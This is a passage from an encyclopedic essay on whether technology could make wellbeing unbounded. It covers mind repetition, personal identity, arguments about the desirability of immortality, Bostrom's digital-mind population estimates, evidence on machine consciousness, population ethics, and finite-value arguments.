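- The survey did not say whether an "experience" meant a minute or a month, and it relied on memories that were often years old. Gómez-Emilsson himself acknowledges that it lacked scientific rigour.

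Other evidence suggests that ordinary ratings are closer to linear. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* cites a pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, in which 56% of respondents said they treated the steps on a 0–10 wellbeing scale as equal. The paper suggests that both findings could be right if people use equal steps up to about 8 and then squeeze everything stronger into the last two points. This is plausible, because someone who has already rated a good holiday an 8 has little room left for falling in love. If so, happiness surveys would miss most of the difference between very good experiences and the best ones. But a lognormal curve has no upper limit, so it can describe human pleasure only up to the maximum a human brain allows.

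## Whether an endless life would keep getting better

Even if the intensity of a mind's pleasure has a maximum, the mind can have more pleasure in total by living longer. Mild contentment would eventually add up to more than any brief ecstasy if the later years stay as good as the earlier ones and belong to the same person. Both conditions are hard to meet in an endless life.

### Why a finite mind repeats itself

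Like any computer with finite memory, a mind with *n* bits that follows fixed rules and receives nothing new from outside must repeat itself within 2ⁿ steps, and it then goes round the same loop forever. At a billion steps per second, a 100-bit mind could go about 40 trillion years without a repeat if its rules led it through every state in turn. If each state instead led to another more or less at random, the first repeat would typically come after roughly the square root of 2ⁿ steps, or about two weeks for the 100-bit mind, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. But for a mind with 10¹⁵ bits, even the square root has about 150 trillion digits, and the mind would run out of energy long before it repeated itself. Exact repetition is therefore a problem only if the life is literally endless.

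The mind would not notice the repetition, because its memory would be in exactly the same state as before, so it would be no more bored the millionth time than the first. Whether the repetitions add any value is disputed. Few people would call a second identical year of torture harmless, and if repeated pain counts, repeated pleasure presumably does too. Someone might still object that a second identical year adds nothing, because nothing new happens in it. If repeated pleasure counts, a life that repeats could contain an unlimited total of pleasure, but it couldn't keep getting better, because the mind would have to lose every improvement before the loop could start again.

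Random events or news from outside would break the loop. But the mind would still have only 2ⁿ states, so it would return to at least one of them infinitely often, each time with no trace of anything that had happened since it was last in that state. A mind that lives forever must therefore repeat its experiences, forget some of them, or keep growing.

### How fast a mind would have to grow

A mind needs very little memory growth to avoid exact repetition. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible states, so the mind needs only one more bit each time its age doubles. Dyson's proposed memory, whose capacity grows with the logarithm of time, could in principle provide that. But a mind could avoid repetition just by counting the days, even if every day were otherwise the same. To remember everything that happens to it, it would need memory that grows in proportion to its age.

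Yudkowsky (2009), in *Continuous Improvement*, considers a more demanding aim, a life that gets better by a fixed percentage every year. People might need this because they notice changes relative to what they are used to, as Weber's law states, or because larger minds form larger memories and must keep growing to absorb them. If the value of a life rises with the cube of the brain's size, improving by 2% a year requires the brain to grow by about 0.67% a year, or tenfold every 350 years. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so Yudkowsky calculates that growth would have to stop after around 28,000 years.

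The table compares the three aims for a mind that starts with 10¹⁵ bits and could eventually store one bit per atom in all the Milky Way's ordinary matter, converted to carbon. The comparison does not account for the speed of light.

| Aim | Growth in memory | How long the galaxy would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Never repeat a state exactly | One more bit each time the mind's age doubles | A number of steps with about 3 × 10⁶⁶ digits |
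| Remember everything | Another 10¹⁵ bits each century | About 10⁵⁴ years |
| Improve by 2% a year, if value rises with the cube of size | Tenfold every 350 years | About 18,000 years |

The last figure depends heavily on the cube. If value doubled with every added bit, improving by 2% a year would take only one new bit every 35 years. Yudkowsky doubts that value could grow faster than that with added bits, but he does not rule out this rate. He also suggests, partly as a joke, that a machine might feel more pleasure just because it stored a larger number in its pleasure centre. The common 64-bit format goes up to about 10³⁰⁸, enough for nearly 7,500 years of 10% annual improvement, and it has a special code for infinity. But nobody knows what a computer must do to feel anything, and storing a large number may have no effect.

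### Whether the same person is still there

Someone who grew that much might not survive the change. In *Future Minds*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2008) imagines a person who adds memory circuits to their brain in 2025, extends their life in 2040 and is almost entirely artificial by 2600. She argues that if the mind in 2600 is a different person, then choosing this path amounts to suicide, however happy that mind may be.

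Many futurists answer that a person is a pattern of memories and mental abilities, which can survive a change of material. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. Schneider calls this view patternism and raises three objections:

1. **Lost memories.** In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid described an officer who remembered a flogging from his boyhood, and who later became a general. The general remembered his days as an officer but not the flogging. If shared memories make two people the same person, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the boy is not the general. That is a contradiction.
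2. **Duplicates.** Suppose a machine scans an astronaut's brain and builds an exact replica on another planet. If the astronaut survives the scan, the replica is clearly a different person, although it has the same pattern. Schneider argues that destroying the original would not change who the replica is.
3. **Gradual replacement.** Suppose doctors replace 1% of someone's neurons with silicon at each visit. After the first visit the patient is surely the same person. After the last, Schneider thinks, the result resembles the replica, yet no single visit could have made the difference.

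The usual reply to Reid is that a person survives through a chain of overlapping memories, even if the person's earliest and latest stages share no memories. This would also cover a mind that grows or forgets slowly. Schneider allows that some gradual version of patternism might work, but says its defenders must explain which changes are too abrupt. Her third objection proves too much, because the same reasoning would imply that no man is bald, since no single hair makes the difference between a bald man and one who isn't.

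The problem of duplicates is more serious. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), Schneider discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a man with a brain tumour pays to move into an android body. After the scan he is still in the scanner and still ill, while a healthy copy begins its own life. Schneider considers adding a rule that, to survive, a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. This would rule out survival by copying, but not by slow growth.

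Even if a chain of memories preserves the person, it may not preserve what people care about. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, which comes in degrees. A mind that has forgotten its first million years has almost no such connection to them. On Parfit's view, someone alive today has little selfish reason to look forward to that mind's happiness, so an endless life with a finite memory may be no better for that person than a very long one.

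### The Makropulos case

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would be unbearable even for someone who remained the same person. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, later an opera by Leoš Janáček. Elina Makropulos has been 42 years old for 300 years, thanks to an elixir that her father invented. Everything now bores her and leaves her cold, so she refuses another dose and dies. Williams's argument runs roughly as follows:

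1. Some desires matter only if one is going to be alive anyway, such as wanting to eat when hungry. Others give a person a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to bring up a child or finish a book. Williams calls these categorical desires.
2. An endless life is worth wanting only if the person who lives it is oneself, and if that person's future suits the aims one has now.
3. If a person's character stays the same, only a limited range of things can matter to them. Given enough time, all of those things will have happened, and nothing will be left to live for.
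4. If their character changes enough to give them new interests, the future no longer suits the aims that made them want to go on living.
5. Either way, nobody has reason to want to live forever.

The fourth step seems too strict. Few ten-year-olds have the aims they will have at forty, but that gives them no reason to hope to die young. Changes a person makes gradually, for reasons that seem good at the time, need not make the later life worthless to the earlier self.

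Williams's argument also has little to do with eternity. In an article for IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher John Danaher discusses Samuel Scheffler's objection that Williams's examples, if persuasive, apply to much more than eternal life. Elina Makropulos was totally bored at 342, so her case counts against any very long life, including those that medicine might one day offer. One could also dismiss it as the story of one unlucky woman whose character may have been unusually narrow.

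John Martin Fischer attacks the third step in *Why Immortality is Not so Bad* (1994). Some pleasures exhaust themselves. Someone who climbs a mountain only to prove that they can has no reason to climb it again. But others, such as good food, sex, music and prayer, are repeatable. Against Professional Philosophy (2020) explains that Fischer means these pleasures have to be spread out over time, not repeated mechanically.

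If a piece of music gives full pleasure to anyone who has not heard it for ten years, a person who listens to one piece a day could enjoy music forever with only about 3,650 pieces. This works because appetites return and memories fade, so Fischer's case relies on a little forgetting, which would threaten identity if it went further. His case also supports the claim that an endless life could stay good, not that it would keep getting better.

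Williams's critics have also proposed desires that might never run out. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to understand the universe, and mentions love and friendship. In *Immortality and Boredom* (2014), Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish desires for one's own experiences from desires about other people. A parent's wish for a child to flourish might last as long as the child lives, because the child's life keeps changing. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also separate several kinds of immortality and boredom, and conclude that immortality is not necessarily boring.

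The philosopher A. G. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's claim, arguing that some people with unusual minds might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. The bet is bad mainly if it is irreversible. If people can choose to stop living at any time, as Kurzweil predicts, they risk much less.

### How much novelty there is

In his "fun theory", Yudkowsky asks how much there is to enjoy. *Complex Novelty* (2008), one of his essays on the subject, starts with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer lives in a computer, and his software gives him a new passion from time to time. He has written more than 300 comic operas and made discoveries in mathematics, but he is now happily carving his 162,329th table leg. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying, because the last leg taught Peer nothing new.

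Yudkowsky writes that "learning is fun, but it uses up fun." Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time may discover general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps two pieces and leaves almost everything else in place. A second cube, even a larger one, is less exciting because the same ideas apply. A cleverer mind therefore uses up the fun at its level sooner, but it can also enjoy problems that a simpler mind could never understand, as humans enjoy puzzles that baffle chimpanzees. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzees', but Yudkowsky thinks people have far more than four times as much fun available to them. A mind that kept growing might always move on to new kinds of problems before it had exhausted the fun at its current level.

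Yudkowsky looks for evidence that the levels never end in the Busy Beaver numbers. There are finitely many Turing machines with a given number of internal states, and the Busy Beaver number is the most steps any of them takes before stopping. The numbers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and in 2024 an online collaboration proved that the number for five is 47,176,870. No program can produce the whole list, because such a program would solve the halting problem. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest that larger machines keep showing new kinds of behaviour, with no single insight that covers them all, though he calls the argument inconclusive.

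New facts could keep coming forever without staying interesting. Each digit of Chaitin's Omega is a new mathematical truth that does not follow from the earlier ones, yet the digits look like coin tosses. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that solving one more arbitrary mathematical problem seemed no better than carving one more table leg. Deep discoveries may also come mostly at the beginning. Babies learn that objects still exist when out of sight and that other people have minds, and few later discoveries change as much.

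Yudkowsky doesn't think novelty is enough, either. *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his summary of the theory, recommends that a person's life should keep getting better, that improvements should sometimes come as a surprise, and that events should have lasting consequences. He argues that playing one excellent video game after another does not make a life story. A mind that forgot each century before the next would not have a life story in this sense, even if it enjoyed every day.

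### When nothing needs doing

Bostrom (2024) raises a different problem in his book *Deep Utopia*. He imagines a "post-instrumental" world, in which no practical task needs human effort and people can redesign human nature. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that machines would make even self-improvement pointless. Tiny robots could keep a body fit while its owner slept, and brain editing could replace study.

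The Astral Codex Ten essay *Book Review* notes that engineers in such a world could simply remove boredom, which leaves the question of whether people's good feelings would be warranted. For example, Peer is never bored, but that doesn't make table legs interesting. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) reports that Bostrom also asks whether long lives and huge populations would use up everything interesting.

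Bostrom suggests several sources of purpose that machines could not take away. People could set themselves goals that require their own effort, which he calls artificial purpose. The Independent gives the example of climbing Everest. A machine could carry someone to the summit, but they wouldn't have climbed it. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes another source, the "gift of purpose", which comes from a friend needing something from one person in particular. For example, a friend might want you to sing at her wedding, even if someone else could sing better.

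These purposes may not make a life meaningful. According to a theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world. Human effort could no longer do that if machines did everything better. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and that utopia would offer more opportunities for this than the present world does. He adds that intense pleasure and beauty could make up for some loss of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure and beauty against meaning. Without that explanation, we can't tell whether a life that gained pleasure but lost purpose would be better.

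### The experience machine

In his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick used a thought experiment to test whether pleasure is all that matters. In it, a machine can give you any experiences you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you would come out for a few minutes to choose your next experiences. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, even if the machine guaranteed more pleasure than reality. He concluded that people want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them, that they want to be a certain kind of person, and that they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

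Later experiments suggest that people refuse partly because they prefer whatever life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He told American students to imagine that they were already in such a machine, and asked whether they would leave it. Their answers depended on what he told them about the life outside:

| Life outside the machine | Would stay in the machine |
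|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| No description | 46% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

In 2014 the philosopher Dan Weijers published a similar comparison. When he asked people a version of Nozick's original question, 84% refused to connect. He then asked others to choose for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, so that neither option was more familiar. This time 55% thought the machine would be better for him.

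Attachment to the familiar therefore explains much of the original result, but probably not all of it. If it were the only factor, almost all of De Brigard's students would have stayed in the machine, but about half chose to leave. In Weijers's second case, 45% preferred reality for the stranger, although reality offered less pleasure. Some respondents may have distrusted the machine, and a survey can't settle what makes a life good. But the answers give little support to the view that pleasure is obviously the only thing people value.

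### What theories of wellbeing imply

Theories of wellbeing differ on the two lives the singularity is supposed to offer, one of maximal bliss and one of complete knowledge. Complete knowledge may be impossible, so in the table it means knowing everything a mind could know.

| Theory | A life of maximal bliss | A life of complete knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism: only pleasure and pain matter | As good as any life of the same length can be | Good only if the knowledge brings pleasure or prevents pain |
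| Desire theories: a life goes well if the person gets what they want | Good for someone who wants bliss above all, but perhaps poor for someone who wants real friends | Good for someone who wants to know everything, but not for someone who would rather be loved |
| Objective-list theories: several things are good in themselves, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and achievement | Good in one respect, but lacking if the person has no friends, understands little and achieves nothing | Good in one respect, but possibly lonely and joyless |
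| Hybrid theories: wellbeing is enjoying things that are worth enjoying | Good only if the bliss comes from something worthwhile | Good only if the person enjoys what they know |

Desire theories face a special difficulty when minds can redesign themselves. Peer gets what he wants because his software makes him want table legs. A mind could satisfy all its desires forever by wanting only that two plus two equal four. Defenders usually reply that only some desires count, such as those a person would keep after thinking carefully with full information, but engineers could redesign those desires too.

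Pleasure and knowledge may also conflict. If part of the pleasure of learning comes from discovery, a mind that had learned everything would have lost that pleasure. An objective-list theorist could add that it would have no intellectual achievements left to make. Engineers could replace the lost pleasure with another kind, which would satisfy a hedonist but not necessarily anyone else.

### Haydn and the oyster

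Hedonism gives the simplest argument that an endless life has unlimited value. If each year contains at least a fixed amount of pleasure, the total eventually passes any finite level. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart saw in the 1920s that this applies even to a creature with almost no mental life. Roger Crisp later illustrated the idea with a soul waiting to be born, which can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who lived for 77 years, or the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live for as long as the soul likes. If each year of Haydn's life contains a thousand times as much pleasure as a year of the oyster's, the oyster's total pleasure exceeds Haydn's after 77,000 years.

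McTaggart accepted that the oyster-like life would be better if it were long enough, although he knew that many people would find this repugnant. John Stuart Mill had offered a way to avoid this conclusion. He held that some pleasures are so much higher in quality that no amount of a lower one could replace them. But one could pass from Haydn's pleasures to the oyster's through a long series of steps, each slightly less pleasant than the last. On Mill's view, somewhere in the series no length of time at one level could make up for a short time at the level just above it, and it is hard to believe that such a small difference could matter so much.

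One could also deny that a long enough oyster life would be better than Haydn's by arguing that each extra year of the same pleasure adds less value than the one before. If the additions shrink fast enough, the oyster's total never reaches Haydn's, however long it lives. But then a mind that spent eternity at the peak of bliss would also have a life of only finite value.

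## How much wellbeing many minds could add up to

Total pleasure can also grow if there are more minds to feel it. Each mind could live a life of ordinary length and intensity, which avoids the problems of endless boredom and changing identity. The size of the total depends mainly on whether digital minds can feel anything and whether the happiness of separate minds can be added together.

### Bostrom's estimate

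Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He used three figures:

- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
- Machines built around one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second.
- Simulating a human brain takes at most about 10¹⁷ operations per second.

The supercluster could therefore run 10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ human minds at a time. If each life lasts a century, humanity loses 10³⁸ possible lives for every century it delays settling the supercluster. That is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. He also gives a figure for readers who doubt that minds can run on computers. With ten billion biological people around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ possible lives.

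Whether minds run on computers or live in bodies matters most, because it changes the answer by a factor of 10¹⁵. Computers could support more minds because they would capture all of a star's light, whereas the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's. Bostrom's digital minds would not use especially little power. If each star is as bright as the Sun, 10²⁵ minds would share its power and get about 40 watts each, roughly twice what a human brain uses. The figure of 10⁴² operations is also compatible with known physics. At room temperature, Landauer's limit would allow the Sun's power to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits per second.

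Bostrom concludes from such numbers that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste less than 1% of the available time. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept that delay if it makes permanent failure even one percentage point less likely. Bostrom also assumes that the future lives would be worth living. If they were miserable, the same multiplication would give an astronomical amount of suffering.

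### Whether digital minds can feel

Bostrom's larger figure measures happiness only if simulated minds are conscious. Nobody has simulated a human brain, so the current debate is about language models. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) gives two main reasons for believing they feel nothing. He thinks consciousness probably evolved to help living bodies stay alive, and a language model has no body to keep alive. He also argues that a model's statements about its feelings are circular evidence. For example, Anthropic trains Claude on a document that calls Claude's moral status uncertain, and Claude's answers then repeat that uncertainty.

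The point about circularity is a good reason to ignore models' statements about themselves, but it doesn't show that they feel nothing. If a model were trained to deny having feelings, its denials would be just as uninformative. The argument from biology would matter more for Bostrom's estimate, because it might apply even to a perfect simulation of a brain. But it is unclear why feelings should depend on keeping a living body alive, when engineers could also give a machine something to keep stable.

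Suleyman has since clarified that he does not rule out conscious AI. Landymore (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* that Suleyman would change his mind about present systems if evidence emerged, but he thinks building conscious ones would be reckless. If developers followed his advice, they would deliberately give up the digital lives in Bostrom's estimate.

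Shevlin expects the question of whether machines are conscious to be settled gradually, if at all. Prosthetic Gods' interview with him, *Are Chatbots Conscious?*, summarises his argument that no single test ever showed which animals are conscious. Researchers instead collected evidence about how animals behave and how their brains work, and he thinks the same will happen with machines. Fortune quotes him saying that the evidence is "increasing quite rapidly". Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, doubts both that AI is obviously not conscious and that it probably already is.

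In 2024 Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues looked for states resembling pleasure and pain in language models by having them play a game for points. They told the models that the highest-scoring choice would cause them pain, or that a lower-scoring one would bring them pleasure. Several models gave up points once the stated pain or pleasure was strong enough. However, the pain and pleasure were only words in the instructions, and a model that has learned from human writing might simply be imitating the choice a person would make.

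In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models can report on their own internal states. He altered the activity inside Claude models to plant a concept, then asked whether they noticed anything. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Some of a model's reports therefore depend on what is happening inside it, which weakens the objection that they merely repeat its training data, but they don't show that the model feels anything.

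Researchers often call such states "functional" pleasure or pain, meaning that they affect a model's behaviour as feelings affect a person's, whether or not the model feels them. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), a paper in this field that uses "valence" to mean how good or bad a state is, cites brain research that separates pleasure from wanting. The same distinction complicates experiments on machines, because a model that acts to reach a state may want it in some functional sense without enjoying it. Lip-licking can show that a rat likes something, but researchers have no agreed sign of liking in a language model.

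Even if there is only a 1% chance that digital minds can be conscious, the expected number of conscious digital minds under Bostrom's estimate is still 10³⁶, or ten trillion times his figure for biological people.

### More wellbeing from the same resources

Digital minds might also be happier than humans, or cheaper to keep happy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is far better than any human at turning resources into wellbeing. They describe several ways to create one:

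- **Lower costs.** Digital minds would not need food, housing or medicine. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life.
- **Fewer limits on pleasure.** Hunger limits how much people enjoy food, and boredom limits most other pleasures. Designers could leave these limits out.
- **Stronger pleasure.** A few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring, but no single meal matters nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and engineers could make pleasures as strong as those pains.
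- **Easy wishes.** If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, a mind could be very well off just by wanting there to be at least fourteen stars.

A mind running a thousand times faster than a human one would experience a thousand years in each calendar year. But Shulman and Bostrom expect that doubling a mind's speed would at first take about twice as much hardware, which could instead run two minds at the original speed. Speeding up a mind would therefore give it a longer life without increasing the total amount of experience the same hardware could produce.

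The best size for a mind depends on how wellbeing grows with size. If wellbeing rises with the square root of a mind's size, replacing one large mind with 100 minds, each a hundredth as big, would multiply total wellbeing by ten. If wellbeing instead rises with the square of size, merging 100 equal minds into one would multiply the total by 100. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be the most efficient at producing wellbeing. If small minds are more efficient, insects may already have more total capacity for wellbeing than humanity.

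### Utility monsters

Nozick used beings of this kind as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total wellbeing. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagined "utility monsters" that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to sacrifice themselves to the monsters. Parfit thought it was hard to imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life, but easy to imagine millions of extra people, for whom utilitarianism could require the same sacrifices.

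Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian would have to give every resource to super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Many moral theories forbid this, but less extreme principles could also leave people with very little. If every digital mind were entitled to the same basic income as a person, and digital minds multiplied quickly, each share would soon be too small to keep a human alive.

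*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the original paper confuses one being that outweighs humans with many beings that outweigh them together. Fast copying creates many ordinary minds rather than one insatiable individual. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's wellbeing has no reason to care about this distinction, but it matters to people who would share resources with a needy crowd and not with a single insatiable being.

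The conflict may be easier to resolve than it seems, because astronomical resources leave plenty for both sides. Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving 99.99% of them to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing. The human share of the Virgo Supercluster would still be about a billion stars, which Shulman and Bostrom think most people would find at least 90% as desirable as having everything. It would be harder to make sure the stronger side kept to the agreement.

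### Whether copies count

Software is easy to copy, so the easiest way to create 10³⁸ happy minds might be to design one excellent life and run it 10³⁸ times. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice.

In a 2006 paper, Bostrom argued that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. An infinite universe would probably already contain every possible human experience. If duplicate experiences added nothing, hurting someone in such a universe would not increase the amount of suffering, which is hard to accept.

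But it can be hard to say how many copies there are. Suppose an engineer slices every wire in a computer lengthwise and insulates the halves from each other, making two computers with thinner wires that run the same program. If each copy counts, the engineer has doubled the happiness without changing any step of the program. It is also unclear whether a computer that does every calculation twice to catch errors would feel twice as much.

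Counting identical lives only once also has strange results. If two simulated people live identical lives, changing the colour of one person's wallpaper would double the lives' combined value, because they would no longer be identical. It seems more natural to say that the more similar two lives are, the less the second one adds.

A rule against exact copies would hardly reduce the total, because a mind with 10¹⁵ bits has far more than 10³⁸ possible states, and designers could make every life slightly different. A preference for real variety would reduce it more. Bostrom acknowledges that variety may increase more slowly as the population grows, but his conclusion holds as long as a large part of value keeps adding up.

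Whether total value could be literally infinite depends heavily on whether repeated experiences add value. Minds of a fixed finite size can have only finitely many different experiences. If repeats add nothing and each experience has finite value, even infinitely many such minds would have a finite total value.

### Total, average and capped views

Philosophers also disagree about how to compare populations of different sizes. Suppose a small world has ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each, and a vast one has 10³⁸ minds whose lives are barely worth living, with a wellbeing of 1 each. In the table, *n* is the number of minds and *T* is their total wellbeing. The formulas in the last two rows are simple examples of their kind.

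| What makes a world better | Small world | Vast world | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 10¹² | 10³⁸ | Vast |
| Average wellbeing | 100 | 1 | Small |
| Total wellbeing above a critical level of 5 per life | 9.5 × 10¹¹ | −4 × 10³⁸ | Small |
| Variable value: the average × *n*/(*n* + 10¹⁰) | 50 | 1 | Small |
| Capped total: *T*/(*T* + 10¹²) | 0.5 | Almost 1 | Vast, but less than twice as good |

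If the minds in the vast world were as happy as the people in the small one, the vast world would be better on every view except the average one, on which the two would be equally good.

Each view has consequences that many people reject. The total view implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than billions of excellent lives, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This resembles the claim that a long enough oyster life is better than Haydn's, but with extra minds instead of extra years. The average view avoids this, but implies that if everyone alive were in agony, creating more people in slightly milder agony would be an improvement.

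On the critical-level view, creating someone with a slightly pleasant life makes the world worse. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that this could apply to a future full of happy but short-lived digital minds. Each might enjoy every moment but not live long enough to reach the critical level.

One could also deny that creating happy people is valuable. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On that view, Bostrom's 10³⁸ possible lives are no loss if nobody ever lives them. But Shulman and Bostrom note that a strict version of it would also mean that people have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

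### When value levels off as resources grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all free and wonderfully happy, living on Earth or beyond it. If value rises in proportion to the resources people use, this utopia would have almost none of the value possible. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even a flourishing Milky Way would have only about one 20-billionth of it.

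Many people would find that too demanding and might prefer a view on which value levels off. Suppose that *G* solar systems of flourishing people have a value of *G*/(*G* + 1). One solar system then has a value of 0.5, nine have 0.9, and all 10²² stars within reach have almost 1, so spreading from one star to all of them would not quite double the value of the future.

However, Forethought's essay argues that most views of this kind are less easily satisfied than they seem. The result depends on what the ceiling applies to:

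- **The value of the whole universe.** The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, the curve is almost a straight line, and humanity's contribution is again roughly proportional to its resources.
- **Humanity's good and bad effects, counted separately.** Suppose people fill 10²² stars with happiness but one star's worth of their resources produces misery. The happiness has a value of almost 1 and the misery has a value of −0.5, so the result is slightly worse than one happy solar system with no misery.
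- **Humanity's good effects minus its bad ones.** A little misery now makes almost no difference to a very good future. But if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled a million galaxies of happiness, adding a single happy solar system would raise the value from 0 to 0.5.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that nearly every plausible view makes a near-best future hard to achieve. They find the last of these views the least demanding but also rather implausible. Their argument does not rule out a ceiling on value. If that ceiling is low, technology could increase total happiness enormously without making the future enormously better.

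### Why the total would be finite

Even if value has no ceiling in principle, Sandberg and Manheim argue that physics limits how much of it anyone can create. Their argument has four steps:

1. Only a finite amount of matter is within reach, and it can support life for only a finite time.
2. Every mind needs some matter or energy, so the number of minds is finite. Even if a single bit were enough for a mind, no more than 8.3 × 10¹²¹ could exist at once in the reachable universe.
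3. A finite amount of matter has finitely many distinguishable arrangements, so the best one is only finitely many steps above the worst.
4. Each mind can therefore assign only finite value to any outcome, and adding up finitely many finite values gives a finite total.

The fourth step of the argument is the weakest because, as with the pleasure of a single mind, counting the increments of pleasure does not limit their size. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite numbers can represent any choice between finitely many outcomes, which is enough if value is just a guide to decisions. People who think of pleasure as a real quantity must also assume that no mind can feel an infinite amount of it in one moment.

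One objection is that some goods, such as friendship and knowledge, cannot be compared. Sandberg and Manheim answer that people could still rank many outcomes, since more of both is better than less of both, and that each such ranking would have finitely many steps.

The universe may also contain infinitely many happy beings beyond the cosmic event horizon. Random motion might produce infinitely many brief conscious brains long after the last stars have died. But nobody can control how many there are or how they feel. Under this argument, the universe could therefore contain infinite value, but people or machines could not add an infinite amount to it.

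### Goods said to be infinitely better than others

Some people believe that no number of minor pleasures could be worth one human life. Sandberg and Manheim call such preferences lexicographic, because they work like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In a finite universe, large finite numbers can represent one such preference, as with comfort and bliss, or several at once.

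Suppose that A is infinitely better than B, that B is infinitely better than C, and that at most *M* of each can exist. Sandberg and Manheim give each C a value of 1, each B a value of *M* + 1 and each A a value of *M*² + 1. The value for A is too small. If *M* is 2, one A is worth 5, but two Bs and two Cs together are worth 8, so the lesser goods wrongly outweigh A.

Giving each A a value of (*M* + 1)² solves the problem. The most that all the lesser goods can be worth is

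*M* + *M*(*M* + 1) = (*M* + 1)² − 1

which is always one less than a single A. If *M* is 2, an A is now worth 9. Ordinary numbers work in the same way. With at most nine units and nine tens, the total can't exceed 99, so a single hundred always wins. The method extends to any finite number of goods, so Sandberg and Manheim's conclusion survives the mistake.

As an illustration, they calculate that turning the whole Milky Way into fruit would produce about 2 × 10⁴³ bananas or 3 × 10⁴⁵ blueberries. Suppose someone would not give up one human life for any number of bananas, or one banana for any number of blueberries. With the corrected formula, a life is worth about 9 × 10⁹⁰ blueberries, which is less than a googol.

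The method works less well when outcomes are uncertain. With *M* = 2, a one-in-ten chance of an A is worth 0.9, less than a guaranteed C, but someone who thought A infinitely better than C would take the chance. A higher value for A would fix this case, but no finite value is high enough for every probability. Sandberg and Manheim respond that some probabilities are too small to use in decisions, because the universe could not hold enough evidence to convince anyone that such an unlikely event had happened.

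## Decisions when utility is unbounded or infinite

The laws of physics probably keep total wellbeing finite, but an infinite outcome could still matter if it has any chance of happening. How much it matters depends on whether utility has an upper limit. If it doesn't, a tiny chance of an infinite outcome can outweigh everything else a person cares about.

### Extinction risk and infinite wealth

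Charles Jones is one of the economists whose growth models can reach infinity in finite time. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a journal published in 2024, he asks how great a risk of human extinction people should accept in return for such growth. He assumes that a person's utility in a given year depends on consumption, the goods and services they use:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − γ)

Here *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, *ū* is a constant, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Being dead has a utility of zero. If γ is above 1, the last term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility rises towards *ū* but never exceeds it. If γ is exactly 1, a logarithm replaces the last term, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit.

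Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption. With γ = 2, utility is then 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. Utility is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, 6.99 if it rises a hundredfold, and 7 if it is infinite, so infinite wealth would make a year of life only one sixth better than it is now.

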